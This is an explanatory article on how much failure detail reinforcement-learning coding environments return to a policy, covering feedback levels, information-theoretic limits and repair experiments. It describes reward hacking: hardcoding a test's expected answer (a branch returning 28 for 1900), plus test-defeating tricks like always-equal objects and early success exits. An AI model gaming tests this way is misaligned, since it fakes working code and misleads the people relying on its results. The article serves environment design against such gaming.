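# How much failure detail a coding environment should show the model it trains

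## What a coding environment can tell a model about a failed test

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programming suits this method because a machine can do the scoring. The model writes a program, and software called the *environment* runs it against unit tests. Each test calls the code on one input and compares the result with a known answer. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it chooses what code to write next.

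When a program fails a test, the environment can return nothing, only the word "failed", or more detail, up to a full printout of the error. More detail makes the fault easier to find, but it may also include the answer the test checks for. The model can then write that answer into the program without solving the task.

### The course of an episode

An *episode* covers the policy's work on one task, from the first prompt to the final graded program. The policy reads a description of the task and replies with a program. The environment runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated process with limits on time and memory, so that an endless loop or a stray file deletion does no harm outside it. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng et al., 2024), which trains models to use execution results, allowed one gigabyte of memory and ten seconds per test when a problem didn't specify its own limits. If the program fails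 and the policy has attempts left, the environment may add some text about the failure to the conversation, and the policy tries again. *RLEF* allowed three attempts. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026), where the task is to repair a bug in an existing codebase, allowed a first patch and up to five revisions.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) has a compact notation for this loop. Before attempt $t$ the policy sees

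$$s_t = (x, y_1, o_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the task, each $y$ is an earlier program and each $o$ is the *execution feedback* on it, meaning whatever text the environment returned after running the code. The episode ends when a program passes the tests or when the policy has used up its $T$ attempts. With $T = 1$ no later attempt exists to read the feedback, and only the score matters. With more attempts, somebody has to decide what goes into $o$.

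### The reward and the feedback text

The score and the text travel by separate channels. The reward is a number that goes to the training algorithm. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the two usual choices, a binary reward that only a program passing every test can earn and a pass-rate reward equal to the share of tests passed. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several programs for the same task. In the version that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues use as their baseline in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), it then subtracts the group's average reward from each program's own. With a binary reward, if one program in four passes, its reward of 1 becomes +0.75 and each of the other three gets −0.25. The update then makes the tokens of the first program more likely and those of the others less likely, without showing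 the policy any of these numbers.

Feedback text enters the model's context, where it can change the next program the model writes while the weights stay the same. The text doesn't carry over after the episode ends.

Either the reward or the text shown to the model can be detailed while the other is bare. *RLPF* (2026) grades failed programs by how far they got: −0.05 if the reply contains no program, 0 if the program does not compile, +0.05 if it crashes and +0.10 if it runs but prints a wrong answer. This reward is fairly detailed, but it gives the policy no text. Gehring and colleagues' environment returned full error reports, but the score at the end of an episode was either +1 or −1, with a small penalty along the way for replies that contained no valid code.

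Hübotter and colleagues' method deliberately uses the failure report to compute the weight update. After a failure, the same model scores its failed program again, this time with the report in its prompt. Training then moves the model's token probabilities without the report towards its probabilities with the report. Any information in the report about a test's answer can therefore influence the weights directly. In ordinary training the influence is indirect, because the model reads the report and responds to it, and the reward then reinforces or discourages that response.

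### Visible and hidden tests

Most environments that return text also split their tests into visible and hidden ones. The policy may see the results or contents of *visible tests*, also called public tests, during an episode. *Hidden tests*, or private tests, are used for grading, and the policy never sees their contents or detailed results. Gehring and colleagues gave feedback only from public tests and gave a positive reward only if the final program passed the private tests too. They explained that a policy could otherwise copy expected outputs from the feedback into its next answer.

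Other environments split the tests differently. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the four easiest tests of each training problem public and hides the rest. After a failure, the policy sees one failing public test, and the reward is based on the share of hidden tests passed. In *ExecCritic*, a second model writes the visible test. The environment runs the same test against every patch in a freshly reset workspace, so the model repairing the code cannot weaken it. A hidden evaluator decides whether the bug is fixed, but passing the visible test also counts towards the training reward.

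A policy can still learn something from a hidden test. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) tested models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Their repair loop reported when a hidden test had failed but left out the input and the values.

### Six feedback levels, on one example

Suppose the task is to write a function `days_in_month(year, month)` that returns the length of a month in the Gregorian calendar. The policy submits this:

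```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month == 2:
        return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
    return 30 if month in (4, 6, 9, 11) else 31
```

The program treats every fourth year as a leap year. The Gregorian rule makes an exception for century years, which are leap years only if 400 divides them, so 2000 was one and 1900 was not. Eleven of the environment's twelve visible tests pass. The twelfth fails:

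```python
def test_february_1900():
    assert days_in_month(1900, 2) == 28, "century years need the Gregorian rule"
```

The function returns 29. This is an *assertion failure*, which means the program runs to the end but returns a value the test does not accept. Here is what the environment would show the policy at each of six *feedback levels*.

| Feedback level | What the policy reads |
|---|---|
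| No execution | Nothing about the run; at most an invitation to try again |
| Verdict | `Failed` |
| Counts | `11 of 12 tests passed` |
| Assertion message | `century years need the Gregorian rule` |
| Expected and actual output | `days_in_month(1900, 2): expected 28, got 29` |
| Traceback | `test_calendar.py:14, in test_february_1900`, then `assert days_in_month(1900, 2) == 28, "century years need the Gregorian rule"`, then `AssertionError: century years need the Gregorian rule`, then `assert 29 == 28` |

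The first level takes more care to build than it seems to. If the environment asks for another try only after a failure, the model can infer from the request that its last program failed. Gehring and colleagues avoided this in a comparison run without feedback by always asking for two more programs, whether or not the previous one had passed.

A *verdict* is a report of only whether the program passed or failed. Programming contests give roughly this much detail. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes official judges that return an authoritative verdict without explaining the failure or showing the failing input, and that also limit the number of submissions. An environment can also report how many tests passed. Passing eleven of twelve tests suggests that the program fails on a rare case, while passing two of twelve suggests that the whole approach is wrong.

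The assertion message in the example contains the requirement but not the year or the answer. At the fifth level, the policy gets the input and both values. Gehring and colleagues used this format for wrong answers, with one entry per failing test. A *traceback* is the printed chain of calls and source lines that led to an error. In the example, the error arises in the test, so the chain ends in the test's source code.

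### Two ways to use the number 28

A policy that has read "expected 28, got 29" can do what the author of the test hoped for and replace the February branch:

```python
    if month == 2:
        leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
        return 29 if leap else 28
```

Or it can leave the faulty rule alone and put two lines above it:

```python
    if year == 1900 and month == 2:
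        return 28
```

Both programs now pass all twelve visible tests. A hidden test on February 2100 distinguishes them, because the first program correctly returns 28 and the second returns 29. A hidden test on February 2000 would not distinguish them, because both correctly return 29, but it would catch a third program, whose author concluded from the 1900 failure that century years are never leap years. This general but wrong rule resembles what Chen and colleagues call logic overfitting, where a model changes the program's general logic to fit the test it has just seen.

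The two added lines are an instance of *hardcoding*, which means writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer without computing it. Anthropic's (2025) system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers this behaviour under reward hacking. In the passage from the card that Taucher (2025) quoted on a mathematicians' chat forum, "hard-coding" means outputting expected values directly, while "special-casing" means writing solutions that are not general enough. The branch for 1900 fits both descriptions. *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, uses "input special-casing" for chains of `if` statements keyed to exactly the inputs in the tests. It exposes them by changing the input slightly, as the test on 2100 does. It also searches a program for constants that appear in the tests, with a warning that common constants are usually harmless.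 Here the suspicious constant is 1900, while 28 would be harmless because any correct version of the function contains it.

However, a branch for one particular input is not always hardcoding. Many legitimate algorithms treat zero or an empty list separately, and sometimes the specification itself has an odd exception. Microsoft Excel has one for this date. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, Excel reproduces an error from Lotus 1-2-3 for compatibility but handles 2100 correctly. A function that had to match Excel's dates would need a branch for 1900 as part of a correct solution.

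Some ways of cheating a test don't require knowing its answer, so an environment cannot prevent them by printing less about failures. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) studies an environment where a policy could return an object that compares equal to everything, or end the test process early with a success code.

### What the example trades off

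The line "expected 28, got 29" helps the model repair its code because it points to February and, with the input 1900, to century years. It also lets the model hardcode the result, because it contains the complete answer to that test. An environment that shows this much detail cannot help with repair without also making hardcoding possible. A pass/fail verdict gives the model nothing to copy, but the model must then work out whether the fault lies in February, in the 30-day months or in a misreading of the task.

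The assertion message directs the policy to the century rule without giving it a value to paste in. But somebody has to write such a message for every test, and contest-style tests contain only an input and an expected output. The message also, in effect, adds to the task description, so a policy that needs it to succeed has solved a somewhat easier task than the original.

Whether training favours copying the 28 depends on the reward. If the visible tests set it, the general rule and the special case receive the same reward, so training does not favour the rule. Suppose instead that twenty hidden tests set the reward and that the two programs differ on only one of them, which concerns February 2100. The special case then receives 0 under a binary reward, but 0.95 under a pass-rate reward, only 0.05 less than the general rule. If none of the twenty tests covers a century year other than 1900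 or 2000, the hidden tests do not distinguish the two programs.

### Why the levels are not a strict order

Among the six levels above, a higher level does not always contain everything in the lower ones. Adnan and Kuhn use three kinds of feedback that do nest: the verdict, the returned value and a full execution trace. One can compute the verdict from the returned value, and the returned value from the trace. Their trace, though, is not a traceback but a record of the program's variables at every step.

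A crash report can disclose less about a test than the expected and actual output do, even though it is a "higher" level of detail. For example, a program that looks up month 12 in a list whose last index is 11 stops with an `IndexError`. If the environment feeds the program its input as plain text, as contests do, the traceback contains only lines from the policy's own code and reveals nothing about the test. The sample crash report in Hübotter and colleagues gives the error (a division by zero), the line number and the last input, but no expected answer. If the test is instead a Python function that calls the policy's code, the traceback starts inside the test and may include a line such as `assert days_in_month(2023, 12) == 31`, which contains the expected answer.

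The output of a failed assertion also varies. Plain Python prints the source line of a failed `assert`, which includes the expected 28 but not the 29 that the function returned. If the line reads `assert result == expected`, Python prints neither value. Gehring and colleagues rewrote one benchmark's tests as calls to Python's `unittest` library so that the failure messages would include run-time values. The testing tool pytest includes them by default. It prints any custom message alongside the compared values, as its documentation page *How to write and report assertions in tests* shows, so returning the message alone requires filtering the output. How much the message reveals depends on its wording. If it had been "February 1900 has 28 days", it would have given the policy both the input and the answer.

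The levels also don't specify how many failures the policy sees. Chen and colleagues return one failing test at a time, while Gehring and colleagues return every failing public test and, for two benchmarks, list the passing tests as well. Two environments can therefore both be described as showing "tracebacks" but reveal very different amounts of information, so comparing them requires the actual feedback template and a few of the tests.

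## How much each level says about where the fault is

The policy has to find the fault before it can repair a failed program, and the feedback levels differ in how far they narrow the search. Adnan and Kuhn measured that narrowing in bits, then ran an experiment to test whether models can use the extra information.

### Uncertainty about the faulty line

Suppose exactly one line of a 32-line program is wrong, and each line is equally likely to be the faulty line $L$. Five yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining lines, will find it. *Entropy* measures this uncertainty, and here the entropy $H(L)$ is 5 bits. In general, $n$ equally likely lines have an entropy of $\log_2 n$ bits. The entropy is lower if some lines are more likely than others to be wrong.

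After the policy reads some feedback $o$, an uncertainty of $H(L \mid o)$ remains on average. The *mutual information* between the line and the feedback is the difference:

$$I(L;o) = H(L) - H(L \mid o).$$

A report that always cuts 32 equally likely lines to 8 equally likely ones carries 2 bits.

A single test can give three nested kinds of feedback: the verdict $b$, the returned value $y$ and the execution trace $\tau$, which is Adnan and Kuhn's step-by-step record of the program's variables. With the fault $L$, they form a chain, $L \to \tau \to y \to b$, in which each term depends only on the one before it.

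The *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem, states that computing something from an observation cannot add information about the cause. The proof is short. One can split the information that $\tau$ and $y$ jointly carry about $L$ in two ways:

$$I(L;\tau,y) = I(L;\tau) + I(L;y \mid \tau) = I(L;y) + I(L;\tau \mid y).$$

Anyone who has the trace already has the returned value, so $I(L;y \mid \tau)$ is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so $I(L;y)$ is at most $I(L;\tau)$. The same argument applied to $y$ and $b$ completes the result:

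$$I(L;b) \le I(L;y) \le I(L;\tau).$$

The verdict has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit.

A trace carries more information than the returned value when different runs can return the same result. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a function that should begin by adding 2 to its input but multiplies it by 3 instead. A later line takes the remainder after division by 4. With input 4, the intermediate value is 12 instead of 6, and the function returns 0 instead of 2. The trace shows the 12 right beside the faulty line, while a returned 0 could have come from any multiple of 4. With input 5, the intermediate value is 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the test passes despite the fault. Clark and Hierons call this loss of information squeeziness. According to *Coincidental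 Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018), they define it as the entropy of a function's input minus the entropy of its output. If the number entering the remainder step is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to 15, the input has 4 bits of entropy and the output has 2, so the squeeziness is 2 bits.

Adnan and Kuhn's chain does not include test counts, but the same reasoning covers them. The list of individual results determines the count, and the count determines the overall verdict. With twelve tests, the count has thirteen possible values, so it carries at most 3.7 bits, compared with at most 12 for the full list. These are upper limits, and a message such as "11 of 12 tests passed" may carry far less than 3.7 bits.

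A hand-written assertion message can narrow the search more than a complete trace does, because it comes from what the test's author knows about the task. Nobody could compute "century years need the Gregorian rule" from a run of the program.

### A thousand candidate edits

Adnan and Kuhn's next example shows why a policy rarely gets a full bit of information from each verdict. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate edits to a program, all equally likely, and exactly one is correct. Identifying it takes $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. Ten verdicts would be enough if each one split the remaining candidates in half.

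But the policy submits one program at a time, so each verdict tests a single edit, which is correct with probability 1/1000. The average information from that verdict is

$$\frac{1}{1000}\log_2 1000 + \frac{999}{1000}\log_2\frac{1000}{999} \approx 0.0100 + 0.0014 = 0.0114 \text{ bits}.$$

Most of this average comes from the rare success. A failure, the usual result, rules out one of 1,000 candidates and reduces the uncertainty by only 0.0014 bits. Trying the edits in random order would take about 500 attempts on average, but training environments allow only a handful.

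Models do much better than this in practice because they do not consider all edits equally likely. Adnan and Kuhn conclude that when the only feedback is a verdict, most of the guidance has to come from the model's prior knowledge and how it chooses edits. The example also assumes that a failure rules out only the edit just tried. A real failure can be evidence against many similar edits, so 0.011 bits is probably too low for a policy that chooses its attempts well.

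### Why crashes are easier to locate

A fault becomes visible only after the program runs the faulty line (execution), the line corrupts the program's state (infection), and the corruption reaches the output (propagation). The software-testing researcher Jeffrey Voas published this as the PIE model in 1992.

A crash usually occurs at or soon after infection, so its traceback ends near the fault. The interpreter can also detect a crash without any information about the program's purpose. For example, an index beyond the end of a list is an error in any program. An assertion failure appears only after propagation, and its traceback ends in the test. In the leap-year example, it ended at line 14 of `test_calendar.py`, as it would for any fault that gave February 1900 the wrong length. The traceback of an assertion failure therefore adds almost no information about the fault's location beyond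 what the expected and actual values provide.

*An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) tested a method that ranks code by its position in the stack trace, Java's equivalent of a traceback, on 357 real faults from open-source Java projects. Only 90 of the faults caused crashes. The method ranked a faulty statement first for 20 of those 90, twice as many as the next-best technique, and in the top ten for 38. When the testing framework itself raised the exception, as it does for a failed assertion, the method returned an empty list.

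Even for crashes, more than half the faults were outside the top ten. A stack trace contains only the calls still open when the program stopped, so it omits a function that stored a bad value and then returned. *Better Debugging* (2024) formally states that the methods in a crash trace are a subset of those in the execution trace, and that the crash trace may not include the faulty method. In *Anchor* (2020), a study of crashing Android apps, 18% of the crashes had a cause outside the developers' methods in the stack trace. A traceback therefore contains much less than $\tau$, even though it is the most detailed of the six feedback levels.

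Language models also repair crashes more often than assertion failures. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four repair rounds on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. The models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors and about 45% of assertion failures. Knowing where the fault is may explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because an undefined name is also easier to correct once found.

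### Information a model can use

The program and its input determine the trace, so a reader who has both and unlimited computing power could work out every value in it. For that reader, the trace would add zero bits. The inequality therefore matters only for a reader who has not worked out what the program does.

With a trace, a language model can look up a program's values instead of simulating each step to work them out. Adnan and Kuhn suppose that a model simulates each step correctly with probability 0.98. It would then get through 50 steps without an error only about 36% of the time, since $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$.

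Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure for such limited readers. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use. $H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that any member of the family achieves when it predicts $Y$ from $X$. The *usable information* is the improvement over predicting without $X$:

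$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X).$$

"A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" gives the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the ciphertext carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. But a reader who cannot break the cipher can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted. A trace similarly makes information already in a program easier to use. The expected output cannot be computed from the faulty program, so it gives even a reader with unlimited computation new information about the task.

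Adnan and Kuhn add that usable information can fall when the text gets longer. This does not follow from the definition, because Xu and colleagues require every family to include predictors that ignore $X$, which keeps the measure from going below zero. But a language model with fixed weights may be unable to ignore text in its prompt. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and code generation. Longer inputs lowered performance even when the models could recite all the relevant evidence exactly and when the added text was mostly whitespace.

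The evidence on traces is more mixed. In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 buggy programs from three collections, each with a failing test, and compared prompts with and without a trace. Traces clearly helped in two of the six combinations of model and collection, both with GPT-4. On the third collection, which consists of student programs, GPT-4's share of correct fixes fell from 79% to 74% when the prompt included a trace. Traces were typically longer for failed fixes than for successful ones in the other two collections, but shorter in the student programs. Harder programs may produce longer traces, so this comparison can't show whether length caused the failures.

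Their result with condensed traces is better evidence. When GPT-4 condensed each trace before the repair, the share of correct fixes was the highest or second highest among the methods compared in all six combinations, though GPT-4 may have done some of the diagnosis itself. The format alone seems to matter less. In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of writing traces and found that none was consistently best and that traces in general were of limited use.

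### The Breakpoint Debugging experiment

Adnan and Kuhn first tested an ordinary repair loop, in which a model gets a first attempt at each problem and up to five repairs, with an error message after each failure. They used the open-weight model Qwen2.5 Instruct in four sizes (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters) on three benchmarks: HumanEval, 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, and the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, which involve many software libraries. Assertion failures made up 79% of the remaining failures on BigCodeBench, 93% on LiveCodeBench and all of them on HumanEval.

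The experiment proper used only the tasks that ended in an assertion failure, counted once for each model that failed them. On these, the researchers tried a method they call Breakpoint Debugging. It restarts the loop from an empty page, and whenever a program fails an assertion on a visible test, the model gets its own code back with run-time values as comments. For a function that should add up the even numbers in `[3, 8, 1]` but adds the odd ones, the feedback would look roughly like this:

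```python
total = 0             # total = 0
for n in numbers:     # n = 3, 8, 1
    if n % 2 == 1:
        total += n    # total = 3, 4
```

The model also gets the input, the expected output of 8 and the actual output of 4. The tracer shortens long sequences and stops at 6,000 characters. The "one trace" version gives the model a trace of only the first failing test, and the "all traces" version gives it one for every failing visible test. The comparison group made six independent attempts without feedback, matching the other groups' one attempt and five repairs.

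| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Repaired by fresh samples | Repaired with one trace | Repaired with all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) | 261 (25.8%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) | 18 (45.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (4.5%) |

One trace repairs a larger share of failed BigCodeBench tasks than fresh samples do, but Adnan and Kuhn's paper gives two figures for it. One is 29.5%, or 299 of 1,014 tasks. The other, in the abstract and conclusion, is 26.7%, which would be about 271 tasks, but the paper doesn't explain what it counts. It might be a count that stops one call earlier, because the abstract mentions five further generations where the method section has six calls. However, the abstract compares it with the 22.4% for all six fresh samples. The higher figure fits the paper's accuracy results better,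 since accuracy over all of BigCodeBench rises from 71.9% to 78.4% with one trace, which matches 299 repairs, whereas 271 would bring it only to about 77.8%.

Fresh samples solved more than a fifth of the BigCodeBench tasks on which six calls in a repair loop had failed, which suggests that the loop often kept revising a bad first program. Larger models gained less from starting again. The share that fresh samples repaired fell from 26% for the smallest model to 16% for the largest, while the share repaired with one trace stayed between 27% and 33%.

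On LiveCodeBench the order reversed, although the difference of seven tasks could easily be chance ($p = 0.31$). Some of these problems fail only on hidden tests, for which the loop cannot show a trace. This explains at most part of the result, because traces did not help on the public tests either. Ordinary repair passed all the public tests for 27.8% of the problems, and repair with one trace did so for 28.5%. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that contest failures more often come from a wrong algorithm or a misread problem, in which case the trace accurately records a program built on the wrong idea, but they did not label the causes of the failures to check this.

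Traces clearly changed what the models did. With one trace, the share of repair attempts that resubmitted identical code fell from 28% to 8% on BigCodeBench and from 23% to 6% on HumanEval. The share that increased the number of passing tests rose from 13% to 17% on BigCodeBench, so most of the new edits there did not get more tests to pass.

Showing one trace also worked better overall than showing all traces, which is consistent with the point about longer text. One trace made each call 15–21% longer, but it reduced the number of calls enough to cut total tokens on BigCodeBench by 3.9% compared with the original loop. Showing all traces increased the total by 28%.

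The experiment had no group that restarted the loop with ordinary error messages, which on BigCodeBench already contained the expected and actual output. The advantage over fresh samples could therefore come partly from the model reading those two values again after a restart, rather than from the trace. Each configuration also ran only once, on one family of models.

### Knowledge of the fault, the test and the task

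Treating the fault as a single line is a simplification. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) examined 135 real bugs and counted 799 faulty locations, almost six per bug. In the collection those bugs came from, 41% of the fixes added at least one new piece of code, so part of the fault was missing code. The leap-year program lacks a condition for century years, which the model still has to write after it finds the February line.

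More important for training, $I(L;o)$ measures only what the policy learns about the fault, not what it learns about the test. A trace of `days_in_month(1900, 2)` would show that 1900 is divisible by 4 and that the function returned 29, but not that the test expected 28. The message "expected 28, got 29" may carry less information about the faulty line, yet it includes the expected answer. Ranking feedback by how well it locates faults therefore does not rank it by how much it reveals about the test.

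Nor can a trace settle what the task requires. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents with Environment Interaction*, analyse this limit mathematically. They treat a model that revises its code after reading feedback as an approximate form of *Thompson sampling*, a strategy that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. They divide the reward for a program and its tests into a part that running code can reveal and a hidden part, which depends on what the author of the task meant. If $r^*$ is the best possible reward and $r_n$ the reward of attempt $n$, the expected total shortfall over $T$ attempts satisfies

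$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{T} (r^* - r_n)\right] \le \beta\sqrt{C\,T\,\gamma_T} + T\Delta.$$

Here $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ observations can give about the observable part, and $\beta$ and $C$ do not depend on the number of attempts. As long as $\gamma_T$ grows slowly, the first term shrinks when averaged over the attempts. The second term does not shrink, because $\Delta$ is the loss from ambiguity in the task description. If a description of `days_in_month` did not say whether to follow the Gregorian calendar or Excel, running the code any number of times would not settle how many days February 1900 should have.

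The theorem assumes that rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, which Menet and colleagues call a stylised simplification. Its observations are noisy scores, not text, so it cannot rank the six feedback levels. Their experiments used textual reports, which the model condensed before reading. On a hard subset of BigCodeBench, Qwen3-235B reached 63.8% after ten rounds of feedback from the benchmark's own tests, compared with 33.1% when it had to write its own tests. Without feedback, at least one of ten independent attempts was correct on 46.4% of the tasks. According to the theory, the benchmark's tests help more because they settle what the task description leaves open. But the researchers scored the programs on the same tests that supplied the feedback, so the 63.8% may also include programs fitted to those tests.

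## Which kinds of feedback help a model repair its code

Experiments on models with fixed weights show how useful a failure report is before the model has been trained to use it. But each repair attempt also gives the model another chance to write a correct program, so attributing the whole improvement to the report overstates how much the report helped.

### Repair against fresh samples

In *self-repair*, a model revises its own failed program. In *resampling*, it starts again from the task description without seeing the failed program. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Xinyun Chen, Maxwell Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that models could improve their programs using error messages, test results and their own explanations of the code. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2024) then examined whether resampling would achieve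 more with the same computation. In Arimbur's summary, GPT-4 benefited substantially from self-repair, while GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse. Adnan and Kuhn add that the gains were often modest after accounting for the computation used by the repairs.

A short calculation shows why the budget matters. Suppose a model solves a task with probability 0.2 on each fresh attempt. Five independent attempts then produce at least one correct program with probability

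$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 \approx 0.67.$$

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time on its first attempt and 60% of the time after four repairs using feedback. The repairs triple its success rate, but five independent attempts without feedback would do better, succeeding about 67% of the time.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) reports a real case of this. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder solved 56.6% of the 378 tasks in MBPP+, a collection of short Python problems with extra tests, in one attempt. It solved 68.8% with up to eight repairs, each based on the failing input and the expected and actual values, and 74.9% with up to eight fresh samples. The repair loop therefore scored about 12 points higher than a single attempt but about 6 points lower than resampling.

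Some of the early findings don't hold for newer models. All seven models Arimbur tested, including one with only 8 billion parameters, scored higher with repair than with a single attempt. The gains were 5 to 17 points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 on MBPP, the collection from which MBPP+ derives. The models always generated the most likely next token, so repeating the same prompt would normally have returned the same program. The gains must therefore come from the changed prompt, though not necessarily from the content of the error message. In a separate comparison with resampling, Arimbur found that repair's advantage was larger for more capable models.

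### A placebo for the failure report

Even with an equal number of attempts, a repair prompt usually differs from a fresh one by including the failed program, an instruction to correct it, the facts about the failure and much more text. If repair does better, any of these could be the reason. To isolate the effect of the facts, an experiment can use a placebo prompt, which has the same program, instruction and layout but gives general advice in place of the facts.

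İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, ran this experiment on three small models: Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion. The tasks came from MBPP+ and HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. İşcan chose 290 model-task pairs, covering 202 tasks, where none of the model's eight earlier samples had passed the visible tests. For each pair, the model then wrote four new programs under each of five conditions. A pair counted as solved if at least one of the four passed both the visible and hidden tests.

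| What the prompt added to the task description | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh samples) | 26 |
| The failed program | 8 |
| Up to six failed visible tests, without the program | 15 |
| The failed program and up to six failed visible tests | 26 |
| The failed program and general advice (placebo) | 11 |

The failed program was the one from the model that had passed the most visible tests so far. Each failed test appeared as an input with its expected output. The placebo had the same program, instruction and number of bullet points as the condition with failed tests.

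Showing only the failed program worked much worse than showing nothing. Fresh samples, drawn with nothing shown, solved 25 pairs that this condition missed and missed 7 that it solved (adjusted $p = 0.002$). Adding the failed tests made up the whole loss, while adding general advice recovered little of it. Attempts that included the failed tests solved 22 pairs that the placebo missed and missed 7 that it solved ($p = 0.004$), which is evidence that the facts in the tests helped.

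İşcan also checked whether the harm came from the request for "a corrected, different solution", which ended every prompt with code but was absent from the fresh prompts. With this request but no code, the models solved 23 pairs, close to the 26 for fresh samples, so the code or the length it added was the likelier cause. Verma's results suggest that length was not the cause. Adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt made no measurable difference, but adding the model's own failed program did. When the model could see its previous attempt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh samples. Verma calls this anchoring, meaning that the model makes small edits to a program whose whole approach may be wrong.

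Fresh sampling and feedback with code and failed tests each solved 26 pairs, 20 of which the other missed. An environment that split its attempts between the two methods might solve more pairs than either alone, but two separate rounds of fresh sampling would also solve partly different pairs by luck. Feedback might also work sooner, since it had solved 17 pairs after two attempts and fresh sampling only 8. But fresh sampling solved 11 of its 26 pairs on the fourth attempt, even though all four attempts used the same prompt, so luck also affected when it solved them.

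Seeing expected outputs did not increase test-fitting, measured as the share of solutions that passed only the visible tests. With code and failed tests in the prompt, the models passed the visible tests on 35 pairs, and 26 of those also passed the hidden tests. With fresh samples, they passed the visible tests on 42 pairs, and again 26 of those passed the hidden tests. However, these models had not been rewarded for passing the visible tests, whereas a policy in training is.

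İşcan's evidence that the content of the feedback matters is fragile. In a separate sample of 60 pairs, one was solved with the failed tests but not with the placebo, and three were solved with the placebo but not with the failed tests. A later experiment used 69 pairs in which the earlier program already passed at least a third of the visible tests, because İşcan's previous data had suggested that feedback would help most in such cases. Showing the failed tests led to only one more solved pair than the placebo did.

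Verma's placebo, which told the model only that its program was wrong, did about as well as real test output. Test output added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points over the placebo for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Verma's and İşcan's results conflict less than they seem to, because Verma's percentages cover all 378 tasks, including those the model solved on the first try. For the 3-billion-parameter model, 2.6 points is about 10 tasks, or 6.6% of the roughly 152 that needed a retry. İşcan's advantage over the placebo was 15 of 290 pairs, or 5.2%. Verma's experiment was probably too small to detect an effect of that size.

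### Six reports on the same faulty program

*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of feedback on larger models. It used 572 faulty Python programs, one per task. For the 164 tasks from HumanEval and the 230 from CoderEval, which draws its functions from real projects, the researchers planted errors in correct solutions or collected wrong answers from a language model. The other 178 programs came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from GitHub projects. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B each got one attempt to repair every program with each kind of feedback. The table gives the average share repaired.

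| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 90.7% | 43.7% | 56.4% | 63.6% |
| Expert advice | 89.0% | 41.1% | 58.4% | 62.9% |
| Test output | 85.9% | 40.4% | 47.6% | 57.9% |
| Minimal message | 79.6% | 36.1% | 43.5% | 53.1% |
| Code checker | 81.4% | 31.2% | 34.9% | 49.2% |
| Ordinary advice | 72.1% | 30.9% | 43.4% | 48.8% |

The minimal message said only that the code was wrong and asked for a fix, which is effectively a bare verdict. Every condition included the faulty program and the task description, so this message also serves as a rough control. Test output (failing inputs, error traces and expected outputs) improved on the minimal message by 4.8 points.

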